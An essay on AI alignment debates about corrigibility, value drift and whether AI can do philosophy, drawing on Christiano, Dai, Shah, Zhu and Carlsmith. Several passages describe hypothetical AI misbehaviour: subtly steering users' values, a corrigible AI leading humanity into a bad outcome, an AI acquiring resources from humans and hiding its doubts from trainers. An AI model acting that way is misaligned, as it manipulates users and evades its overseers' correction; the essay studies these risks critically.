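Christiano said it was definitely the current user, and agreed that this was the only way to have a basin.

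Some made-up numbers show why that might not be very reassuring. Let g be the gap between a user's values and the AI's picture of them. Every month, the AI's bias moves the user's values one unit in the same direction, and the user's corrections then halve the gap:

next month's g = (g + 1) / 2

If the gap starts at zero, it grows to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1 without reaching it. Anyone who checks whether the AI understands its user will find that it does, even after ten years, when the user's values have moved 120 units.

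Whether an AI's influence on a user's values is bad depends on how those values would have changed without it, and Christiano's reply relies on this comparison. He wanted the AI to affect people's values in the way the user wants, rather than keep them fixed, so that people are no worse off than with normal reflection. Someone who has to answer a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI, and he wasn't hoping for an AI that eliminates the possibility of moral error. He also pointed out that the AI can follow this reasoning itself, and so be as careful as we would be about irreversible commitments and value drift.

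Christiano asked whether value drift from AI was more serious than drift from other technology. Over the last few centuries, people have taken up different kinds of work, sent their children to compulsory schools, and become less religious and less connected to their families. He found it plausible that these changes had a larger unendorsed effect on values than AI will have. He saw no principled reason to think that they improved values while AI will make them worse. An aligned AI, unlike a factory, would at least be trying to keep its unwanted influence small.

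Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than any other change in how people communicate, because all or most interactions between humans would eventually go through AIs. Christiano agreed that the effect would be larger than that of historical changes, but not that it would exceed that of every other change we can imagine. His optimism therefore depends on the AI's good intentions keeping the unendorsed part small, but the AI in Dai's example also has good intentions.

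Dai also worried that small errors in the AI's understanding of how a user wants their values to change could compound into a lot of value drift, and he saw no obvious basin of attraction that would protect against this. He worried too that many users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the outcome will depend largely on the AI's habits. He denied that he was asking for something unrealistic, saying he only wanted an AI that was as competent at philosophy as at science, technology and persuasion. Whether progress will be that even across these fields is a separate dispute.

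Christiano and Dai ended up fairly close. Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems and that they were worth listing explicitly, but he considered them significantly lower priorities. Apart from alignment, he worried most that AI would give people access to destructive technologies without helping them coordinate, and to more AI that existing alignment techniques don't cover. Dai thought separate work on values would be fine as long as the people making strategic decisions about AI knew that somebody had to do it.

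Normal reflection is a reasonable standard, but it is hard to test. Researchers can compare people who use AI with people who don't, but eventually hardly anyone may be living without AI.

### The superintelligent messiah

Zhu imagined how deference could go wrong for a whole civilisation, beginning with a human messiah who is wise, charismatic and sincerely trying to help his followers. He listens to criticism, is open about his plans and never has to restrict anyone, because people are so eager to follow him. Zhu considers him corrigible. But he might also decide that everyone should drink cyanide together, and his followers might happily comply.

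In Zhu's story, a small team builds a corrigible AI just as humanity is about to destroy itself. The AI tries hard to act only in ways its operators would approve of. It defuses the crisis, makes every disease curable, and lets people upload their minds to a virtual world. Some hesitate, but before long 90% of the population has moved in. They ask the AI to make it awesome, and a few years later they have all decided to spend eternity in bliss as Buddhas on vast lotus thrones.

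Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher notices that wild animals are suffering and asks the AI to help them. The AI says that saving them would use computing power it could otherwise spend on the blissful humans. It agrees that those humans would have wanted to help the animals if they had thought about it first, but they never did, and now they would strongly disapprove of any disturbance. The philosopher agrees to wait until there is enough computing power to spare. The AI eventually saves the animals, but it also runs quintillions of simulations of tortured beings to find out how best to keep the humans happy.

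One commenter asked why people who were more intelligent, shared all their knowledge and had far more time to think would make so much worse decisions than we would today. The commenter added that you could tell the same story about a civilisation that never built AI but kept discovering new technologies. Zhu agreed that this could happen, particularly if one group with one ideology gained decisive control. He thought that good ideas usually spread from reasonable people to a few powerful people who listen to them, then to other powerful people, and finally to everyone else. AI could break this chain by giving one group the kind of power his button gives one person. In the story, however, practically everyone makes the same choice freely, without any one group holding that power.

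Another commenter, Ryan, defended corrigibility by arguing that if a corrigible messiah poisoned a few followers, people could tell him to stop, and he would. Ryan accepted that a corrigible AI leaves us relying on human judgement, and suggested using it first to stabilise the world, so that people could do more philosophy before asking for anything drastic. Zhu agreed. He regarded a future in which humanity survives but wastes nearly all its potential as about as bad as extinction, though he acknowledged that this view was probably unusual.

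Zhu had originally claimed that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. A commenter objected that it chooses actions people approve of when they consider them now, so it gains nothing by making them easier to please later. Zhu withdrew the claim, but he still thought that current approval leaves a great deal open. If you follow a long series of suggestions and enthusiastically endorse each one, you could end up in a huge number of places, most of them undesirable. Even with only two acceptable suggestions at each step, thirty steps give

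2³⁰ ≈ 1.1 billion

possible routes. You would approve of every step on any of them, so your approval doesn't determine which one you take.

Another commenter gave a smaller example, in which you ask your AI to help you survive and it converts you to a religion because a church would give you a support group. The overseer allows this because they think religious education is just education, or believe that you think so. The commenter doubted that any objective standard distinguishes manipulation from education, and preferred to call this case a failure of corrigibility.

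Zhu's story is too neat to be a forecast, since it is hard to believe that nobody in the virtual world would object to the thrones. But it shows that people can approve of every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. As a precaution, the AI could describe the likely outcome before anyone begins, but that wouldn't have been enough in the story, because the AI didn't know the details far in advance either.

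### Admitting ignorance and passing the question on

Christiano told Dai that an amplified AI need not solve the long-run problem of what people should value, because it can admit ignorance or delegate to a different process. He was aiming for an AI that could discuss the risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its limited abilities.

Dai replied that this still requires metaphilosophical competence. The AI has to realise that it should admit ignorance, or know which process to delegate to. Otherwise, the user has to be competent enough to overrule it. An AI with poor philosophical judgement might mistreat simulated minds without consulting anyone, because it mistook the work for an ordinary programming job.

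Christiano accepted that recognising your own mistakes may be hard, but he saw no reason to predict a simple systematic error such as overconfidence. He was less concerned about the long run because he thought an AI that behaves reasonably in the short run must already be sophisticated enough to avoid catastrophic overconfidence. However, an AI learns how far to trust itself mainly from cases where somebody can check its answers, and it will get little such practice in ethics.

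Christiano also questioned why Dai had singled out philosophy. An AI might lack other important human abilities, such as negotiating treaties, making laws or anticipating problems five years ahead, so there could be thousands of similar risks. Dai answered that AIs have substitutes for most human abilities. They can calculate the consequences of different options, learn from historical data, or work out a method by philosophical reasoning. But an AI has to know what people value to choose between consequences, and its philosophical reasoning depends on metaphilosophy, so weakness in these two areas would affect many other abilities. He warned that this idea was new to him and might be wrong.

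Shah suggested that people and a corrigible AI could work on metaphilosophy together. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people haven't made much progress on it before human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't be much help. Shah answered that if AI can't help because metaphilosophy is too hard, that will be true whatever people do now, so it's no argument for starting early. He saw no argument for believing that AI would be unable to help because people hadn't tried beforehand.

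Shah seems right about that argument, but Dai had a better one. Even if AIs appeared to help with philosophy, people who hadn't solved metaphilosophy wouldn't know whether the AIs were helping or misleading them.

Later writers have also disagreed about how much people can delegate to AIs. One expects aligned AIs to be assistants with no philosophical views they want to act on, and is therefore fairly optimistic about getting their help. Another argues that at least the first AIs to receive these questions need the right initial attitudes towards the concepts that define a catastrophic mistake. Dai's example supports the second view, because a biased sense of which arguments were good was enough for the AI in it to lead Christiano to a wrong conclusion.

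### Rules for current AI assistants

AI companies already have to decide what their models should do when users are mistaken or changing their minds. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI released a new version on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

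OpenAI's approach is close to Christiano's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally or seek immediate approval, and against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. If the user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

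Under these rules, an AI valet could tell the billionaire that he seems to care about flattery too and ask whether it should count, but it couldn't choose the photos on that basis without telling him. The rules also seem to favour what he asks for now over what he wanted before. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, but Mowshowitz notes that this context shouldn't override the details of a request.

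One of the Spec's five values is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This resembles Christiano's hope for AIs that help people clarify what they want.

OpenAI also added a section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that they should flag any disagreement with decisions. So a model with better moral judgement than its overseers may argue with them but must not resist them.

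The approach also covers OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Spec. So a model could suggest that OpenAI might, on reflection, regret a rule, but it couldn't act as if OpenAI had already repealed it.

These rules prevent much paternalism, but they don't solve the problem of the moving target. Dai's honest AI could follow them sincerely, since it only offers arguments and lets the user decide. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because most people who nearly sent one will be glad the next morning that they didn't. If someone asks for help leaving or joining a religion, people may never all agree on what that person should have done.

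OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can access, understand and help shape, instead of AI that a few people control. If it succeeds, deferring to users will mean deferring to many people who make different mistakes and can argue with each other about them. The deferral objection tends to overlook this advantage. But users will lose some of it if they all take advice from the same model, because a bias in the model's view of moral philosophy would push them all in the same direction.

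Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, called Claude's Constitution. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. Relying on character presumably gives the model's own moral judgement a larger role, which is good if that judgement is sound but risky if it has an unnoticed bias.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. KIberblick concludes that people can learn how well a model follows the Spec only by using the model. That should work reasonably well for angry emails, but much less well for gradual changes in what users care about.

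## Philosophical progress compared with technological progress

Wei Dai worried that even AI that sincerely helped its users would speed up technology much more than philosophy, partly because mistakes in philosophy rarely become apparent. People would then face new choices sooner, without being much better prepared to judge them.

### A helpful AI with the wrong strengths

In December 2018, Dai gave the toy example of a world where nobody has invented nuclear weapons. Someone builds an aligned AI that is extremely good at developing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everybody would prefer the weapons not to exist, but several nations have the AI and each copy does what its own user wants, so governments will ask for bombs out of fear of their neighbours. The AI speeds up the development of the weapons far more than the negotiation of treaties to control them,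 so the world's prospects get worse even though every copy is working properly.

Dai was comparing this with a world without AI. He accepted that such a system could still be better than a world where all the AIs were unaligned.

A commenter doubted that developers could avoid the problem by choosing a design with better strengths, since an AI that serves its user would soon acquire whatever abilities the user needed. Dai agreed that this was an issue and suggested building AIs that are especially good at coordinating, which could agree before anyone built the weapons expert not to develop such weapons. But he wondered whether a corrigible AI would have to let its user override the agreement. He thought that if all else failed, the only way out might be to stop developing AI.

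In the comments on Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Rohin Shah suspected that he had been confusing two claims. One is that technology will advance faster than philosophy, which was presumably true long before AI. The other is that AI will make the gap between them grow faster than it otherwise would.

Even the second claim needs some care. Suppose technology normally advances three units a decade and philosophy one, and a dangerous invention arrives when technology reaches 30:

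| | Technology per decade | Philosophy per decade | Years until the invention | Philosophy done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| AI speeds up both tenfold | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI speeds up technology tenfold and philosophy twofold | 30 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

In the middle row the gap grows ten times as fast, yet people have done just as much philosophy when the invention arrives. Only the last row leaves them less prepared. (The middle row is a little too comforting if some philosophical progress has to wait for a new generation to grow up, because AI doesn't speed that up.)

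### The comparison with complexity theory

Dai expressed the worry in terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much work they take. The class NP consists of problems whose solutions are quick to check, though they may be hard to find. Sudoku is one example. Another is deciding whether a theorem has a proof of at most 1,000 lines, because a reader can check a proposed proof line by line.

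Some claims take more checking, such as the claim that a chess move leads to a forced win. You have to consider every reply, your best answer to each reply, every reply to that answer, and so on. Each extra round moves a problem up a level in what computer scientists call the polynomial hierarchy. Problems with no fixed limit on the number of rounds probably lie outside the hierarchy.

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) compares mathematics with the complexity class NP, because a proof can settle any dispute, perhaps after a couple of rounds of finding and fixing flaws. A philosophical claim has to survive every objection, its defence has to survive further objections, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough. A 20-line proof has only 20 lines to check, but if each statement in a debate has ten plausible replies, a judge who wants to follow them all faces 1,000 exchanges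 after three rounds and 10²⁰ after twenty.

He suspected that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up work that is low in the hierarchy. This is bad if the good kinds of progress are mostly higher up, or if nobody knows how to turn them into problems with checkable answers. HCH has unlimited copies and could in principle follow an enormous debate, but a real system has to stop expanding the tree at some point.

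This is only an analogy, because nobody has defined "philosophical question" precisely enough to prove anything about its complexity. Some philosophical debates also end quickly. Philosophers used to analyse knowledge as justified true belief, until a three-page paper by Edmund Gettier in 1963 persuaded most of them that this was wrong. But they have spent more than sixty years since then trying to agree on a replacement, which fits Dai's picture better.

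He also compared philosophy to a General Turing Machine, a theoretical computer described by Jürgen Schmidhuber that can revise its output. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final answer is right. Someone looking at the current answer can't tell whether it will change again, and people seem to be in the same position with most of their philosophical beliefs.

### Five routes to a good future

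Dai thought that a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. Assuming everything else about the AI goes well, Dai listed five ways to get those answers:

1. People solve all the important problems beforehand and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in, so that the AI can find the answers.
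3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated ones.
4. Everybody agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before people colonise space, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years reflecting.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right. Their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers, and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

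He had started with the first three, and he became slightly more optimistic after other people suggested the last two. But given competition, poor coordination and human safety problems, he found it hard to see any of them working without something going wrong.

A commenter, Shmi, complained that lists of the only possible ways to do something usually show a lack of imagination. Dai answered that these were just the ways people had come up with so far, and that repeated failure to find an easy approach is some evidence that a problem is hard. Shmi agreed, but pointed out that Soviet physicists rejected an approach to particle theory for years because of a mathematical flaw that looked unavoidable. That approach later produced the most precise theory in physics, although the mathematics never became fully consistent. Perhaps AI alignment can also succeed with some of its philosophy unresolved.

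There is another difficulty with arguing from a list, which is that several unlikely routes can add up. If each of the five had a 15% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works would be

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

However, the routes aren't independent. A race between countries would leave too little time for the first two, wreck the fourth and endanger the fifth, so the real figure should be lower than this sum.

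William_S raised the most useful objection, asking whether the hard part was getting a pretty good future or getting the best one. Many people would call it pretty good if their descendants lived happy lives and never worked out what they owed to distant universes. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of getting lucky like this, but didn't think anyone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should rely on it. William_S was then willing to treat the argument as a reason to put more work into philosophy, because a great deal of value is at stake. He didn't take it to show that efforts to get a decent future are doomed, and it doesn't seem strong enough to show that.

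### Why copying philosophers is risky

Dai sees philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. In unfamiliar cases, such as whether insects deserve moral concern, it sometimes leads them to a principled answer, where a machine-learning system would extrapolate more or less at random. Philosophy may work on every kind of problem, but it is painfully slow, so its best use is to find faster methods. For example, people used it to work out how science should proceed, then used science to answer scientific questions. Dai wants to find a faster method for answering philosophical questions too.

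One commenter thought this was a misunderstanding, arguing that philosophers are good at asking questions and separating out manageable problems for the sciences, but terrible at finding answers. Another replied that physics is a part of philosophy that people now treat as a separate field, so philosophy does provide answers. The disagreement was partly about labels, but if the first commenter is right, an AI that imitated philosophers perfectly would give us excellent questions and few answers.

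Imitation is still the obvious way to automate the subject with machine learning. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides a philosopher's reasoning into three parts:

- proposing ideas, arguments and objections;
- evaluating them;
- changing as a result, in ways that affect what the philosopher will propose and find convincing in future.

Dai thought a model might learn the second part fairly easily. Developers would then be tempted to search for the arguments the model rates most highly and ignore the rest. He saw no way to be confident that this wouldn't lead to disaster in the long run. The first part seemed very hard to learn because there are too few examples, and the third because it happens inside people's heads. Somebody might read a book about personal identity and find, a year later, that revenge no longer appeals to them, without writing down how that happened. Two philosophers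 who have published nearly identical papers could still react to next year's arguments in opposite ways.

So a copy could match everything philosophers have concluded so far and still eventually reach different conclusions than they would have. Dai argued that we have no good way of knowing whether the copy is close enough unless we understand the original process.

His point about the first part has held up poorly, since language models now produce arguments and objections on almost any philosophical topic. His point about hidden changes has held up better, because even models that write out their reasoning learned mostly from people who didn't.

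One commenter hoped that imitation would still be enough. Researchers could build successively better models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with each other and with human reasoning they hadn't been trained on, and act only on answers that most of the models considered acceptable. Dai replied that every model might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would test for, because nobody would yet know they existed.

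### Programming the method itself

An AI that copies or consults philosophers treats philosophical reasoning as a black box. The "white-box" alternative is to understand what people are doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy, and then write that down as an algorithm. Dai wanted to understand this at least as well as we understand what mathematicians and scientists do. He hoped that an AI built this way could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and perhaps undo some of the damage if its user's values had already been corrupted.

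Science offers an idea of what success might look like. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical account of learning from evidence, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program L bits long starts with a weight of

2⁻ᴸ

A program that is 10 bits shorter than a rival therefore gets 1,024 times the weight, which is a precise version of the rule that simpler explanations are better. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but it gives researchers a definition of what they are approximating. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and one reply to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) says that philosophy has nothing even remotely like them.

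AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* suggests starting with the way people divide a subject into useful concepts. A physicist mostly doesn't need to know psychology, because earlier philosophical work drew a boundary between the two fields that has held up. A program that found good boundaries would automate part of philosophy, though it isn't obvious how the program would work out whether slavery is wrong.

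Progress on the white-box approach has been slow. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai says he isn't getting far by himself and that almost nobody else is interested. Another researcher told him that making AI philosophically competent wouldn't be very hard and that they had an idea for how to do it, but had been too busy to publish or discuss the idea.

A critic in the comments doubted that there was a problem to solve, because people may just make up their philosophy from their instincts and surroundings, with no right way to do it. The critic also thought that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, that scepticism about metaphilosophy may be a reason to hurry. If there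 are no right answers for an AI to discover, people need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand questions over to something smarter.

### Where Dai and Shah disagreed

Shah wasn't convinced that AI would favour technology over philosophy. Most technology needs experiments in the real world, which produce little data and are hard to automate, whereas plenty of philosophy is already on the internet. He said you could tell a story in which philosophy is easier to automate.

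Dai guessed that there were at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophy papers. More importantly, technology has "ground truth", meaning that experiments, simulations and working products show whether an answer was right. Even a small amount of ground truth makes research less likely to go badly wrong, so developers can push machine learning much further in technology than in philosophy.

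Shah accepted this for systems trained directly on each subject. But he thought there was probably too little data for that, so developers would have to use an indirect method such as amplification, where both subjects depend on human reasoning. In that case the lack of ground truth is a problem for metaphilosophy, but it doesn't imply that AI will help technology more than philosophy.

He also expected AI to have roughly the human profile of abilities, at least if it came soon, because developers seemed to be producing it in much the way evolution produced us. His first guess was therefore that AI would not change the balance. He thought it might even improve the balance, because humans are just barely capable of philosophy and animals aren't capable of it at all, so there may be more room for improvement in philosophy than in technology. Shah called these intuitions extremely fragile and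 probably wrong.

Dai agreed that things could turn out well this way, since humans acquired philosophical ability for some reason nobody understands and an AI might acquire it for the same reason. But he thought it was pretty risky to count on that, and asked what people would do if human-level AI arrived without philosophical ability. Shah granted that this was a strong argument. Dai also thought that AI companies might neglect philosophical ability because customers would pay more for technical ability, and pointed out that the economy already invests far more in technology than in philosophy. But he conceded that this was more a reason for general pessimism than for preferring one approach to another, and Shah agreed.

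Shah and Dai never agreed about whether a corrigible AI could help with metaphilosophy. Shah imagined an AI that would postpone any question likely to corrupt its user until the AI and the user had a theory of corruption. Dai doubted that a fast-moving world would allow such delays. He saw an unpleasant choice between letting philosophy fall further behind technology and helping it catch up with machine-learning methods that might push it in the wrong direction without anyone noticing.

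Shah remained optimistic, but he removed the optimism from the opinion he was preparing for his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it. His argument was that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had disrupted people's values. He acknowledged that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted along the way, we wouldn't see it as corruption.

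### Being able to do philosophy and being inclined to

Seven years later, the discussion has moved towards what developers could train. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, describes philosophy as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which is close to Dai's view. An AI must be able to do this in ways people would endorse on reflection, and it must also be disposed to do so when it makes decisions.

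Carlsmith expects AIs to gain the capability eventually without special effort, since a superintelligence will know better than we do how humans would extend their ideas. His main worry is whether AIs will be disposed to extend those ideas the same way. An AI could describe perfectly how thoughtful people would decide whether pigs may be used in medical experiments, and still decide the question differently.

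Carlsmith uses the word "human-like" deliberately, because he suspects that ethics, at least, may have no objectively correct method, and that people may still care a great deal about having their own complicated, poorly understood method used. If so, teaching an AI ethics is more like raising it in a culture than teaching it chemistry.

But Carlsmith thinks some writers exaggerate how much philosophy AI developers need. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong without disastrous results. A mistake is catastrophic only if it puts civilisation on the wrong path more or less permanently, and it doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to recognise that many of the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone, are bad. Developers could first build AIs that don't go rogue and then use them to work on the subtler problems.

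Work on manipulation can't be postponed, because people will be talking to very capable AIs while they work on everything else. Such an AI could predict how a person would respond to each way of putting a question. It often couldn't ask which ways were acceptable, because the choice might be too complex to explain, there might be no time, or the wording of the request might determine the reply. This is the strongest part of Carlsmith's case for philosophical skill, since it applies even to people who only want AI to help safely with ordinary work.

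To build the disposition, Carlsmith recommends training models on good examples of people reasoning through live decisions, which are more useful here than academic papers. He also recommends studying what models conclude when they have a chance to reflect.

Dai replied that these methods depend on slow and expensive human judgement, which isn't safe when something superhuman is optimizing against it. He also asked whose philosophy the AI should learn, since people disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else or have AIs reproduce the whole range of human traditions, including their mistakes, and he found neither option acceptable. People disagree even about what counts as philosophy. A commenter in another discussion said that analytic philosophers would hardly consider an answer in the style of Jacques Derrida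 to be philosophy, and that Derrida's admirers would react the same way to an answer about evidence and logic.

### When alignment training discourages good philosophy

Carlsmith treats disposition as something developers can train. In December 2025, Dai described how training for alignment might make it worse.

Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are objective moral facts, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about both. An AI that takes this uncertainty seriously can't be sure that serving humans is right, because an objective morality, if there is one, may sometimes conflict with what people want. And if an AI's real values are whatever it would hold after long reflection, they might not match anybody else's. Dai thinks that a wise person in this position would gather generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes, and wait until moral philosophy improves.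 He thinks a wise AI should seemingly do the same, which is alarming if it takes those resources from humans.

Training that rewards only alignment will tend to suppress such thoughts. Dai suggested that the AI might come to deny objective morality with unjustified confidence, or to acknowledge uncertainty in general but never about its own values. It might also keep its doubts and hide them.

The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does, which Dai thinks is true of current designs. One commenter suggested dividing the work among systems that do philosophical research without any sense of themselves as agents, systems that plan on behalf of people and institutions, and simple tools. The commenter wasn't sure whether the conflict would come back in another form. It might, since the planning systems would have to decide what to do when the research systems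 reported that their instructions were wrong.

Another commenter would consider it a huge win if the first human-level AI said it was unsure whether it should obey, as long as it didn't then ruin everything. The commenter saw no conflict with corrigibility if the AI ultimately values a certain kind of relationship with the people it serves. Such an AI could have excellent judgement and still accept a foolish correction, much as a good civil servant carries out a policy they argued against. This answers the worry about motivation fairly well, but the foolish correction would still take effect.

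### Weak and strong competence

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguished two abilities that people often conflate. Weak philosophical competence is skill with complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can test yet, such as whether a new AI design would do something its users would regard as terrible. Strong philosophical competence is skill with all philosophical questions, including those that seem to have no empirical answer, such as the nature of morality.

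The participant who drew the distinction expected AI to acquire weak competence before it reached strong superintelligence, because weak competence is useful and developers can train for it. They can create small artificial problems where they know the answer and the AI doesn't, and keep the training methods that do best. Weakly competent AIs could then help to keep their successors aligned. The participant made no claim about strong competence and was still pretty worried that it wouldn't follow. The other participant put the chance at 30 or 40% that a superintelligence already trying to do what people wanted would be philosophically competent by default.

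This distinction explains part of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Dai. Weak competence may be enough for the next few steps, which are Carlsmith's main concern, but not for settling how humanity should use the rest of the universe.

There are some proposals for turning technological progress into philosophical progress. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, describes an "escalating ladder" that relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Human philosophers grade AIs on their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach, until the AIs are somewhat better than the graders. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. In another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers train many superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might trust intuitions more, for example, while others prefer simpler theories.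 The developers find out which rules work best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask the AIs that use those rules the questions whose answers can't be checked.

Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and admits that both plans could fail. Perhaps the ideal follower of Kant reasons no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, so the ladder could lead to either. Shulman's test has a similar gap, since two AIs that reason equally well could tie on physics and forecasting but still disagree about ethics because they began with different intuitions.

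A podcast from Forethought, a research organisation, raises a further problem: moral conclusions that seem weird to humans may get filtered out, locking in something mediocre. For example, an AI that condemned slavery in 1700 would have seemed weird to many graders. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse also doubted on the podcast that having AIs evaluate each other in this way would work well enough.

### What the results of 2026 show

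AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. According to the Xena Project (2026), about 45% of the mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October came with proof code that a computer can check.

This fits Dai's comparison of mathematics with NP very well. Bentham's Bulldog expects philosophy to advance quickly because, unlike most science, it doesn't have to wait for physical experiments. Mathematics doesn't either, but it also has proofs, which make its answers checkable. Its success therefore can't show that a subject will advance quickly just because it needs no experiments, since checkable answers may account for most of that success.

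OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, provided earlier evidence for this. A participant in the exchange about competence pointed out that it did far better in subjects such as calculus and chemistry than in free-response writing. A commentator quoted there explained that developers could train on the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, which doesn't work where nobody can say which answers are correct. Current models are far more capable, but the pattern seems to have lasted. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

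But open-ended tasks include much besides philosophy, and there is little evidence about philosophy itself. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below doctoral students and professional philosophers but above most undergraduates. If that is right, AI doesn't have the human profile of abilities that Shah expected, since a human who could settle famous mathematical problems at this rate would probably write philosophy at least as well as a doctoral student. But this ranking is one writer's impression. Also, the public models that people ask about philosophy are not always the ones that solve the hardest mathematics, and developers have had less reason to train models for philosophy than for mathematics.

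In a better test, philosophers would grade the reasoning in unsigned papers by models, students and professors. This would show whether AI can do work that philosophers respect, but not whether the conclusions were true, and a model trained to score well might just learn what impresses philosophers. Dai expects philosophy to lag because its conclusions are hard to check, which also makes his prediction hard to test.

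The results are also weaker evidence about technology than they may seem, because proving theorems doesn't require a laboratory. Shah's point about slow, expensive experiments still applies to new drugs and weapons. If those experiments delay technology for long enough, philosophy may have time to catch up.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as one science among others, with its own methods and steady progress by thousands of ordinary researchers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* concludes that, on this view, AIs able to automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The paper still considers Dai more likely to be right.

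If Dai is right, people may not realise it in time. He expected that once AIs were better than humans at most things, it would probably be too late to pause over their poor philosophy. He later noticed one narrow way out, which is for the AIs themselves to recognise that they are bad at philosophy, understand what follows, and say so. He thought they would probably lack this strategic sense by default too, but that it might be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.

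## Idealised humans as a safer source of judgement

AIs may not notice that they are bad at philosophy, and people may have too little time to do it well. Another option is to keep relying on human judgement but give people better conditions for it. In December 2018, Dai suggested that idealised humans could be safer than actual ones. His example was a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, living with other simulated people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment.

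An idealised human's advantage over the original person is that they meet new experiences only when they are ready, and that no powerful AI in the outside world can reach them with a manipulative argument. They needn't be cleverer or kinder. A real user might have only days to decide whether copied minds can vote, but an idealised human could spend 500 years on the question and take a break whenever they got confused.

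This approach handles distributional shift and manipulation better than it handles errors people already have. The simulation would copy an evolved prejudice along with the rest of the brain, though the person would have much longer to notice it.

### Two earlier proposals

The idea of asking what people would want in better circumstances is older than iterated amplification. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

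Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on the volition of humanity as a whole. This is what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Fred's diamond is an easy case, and Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how hard a case is:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
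- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how difficult it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

As these increase, the AI should become reluctant to act but still listen to warnings. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

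In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky later described this as something to try with an extremely advanced AI if you are extremely confident you can align it on complicated targets.

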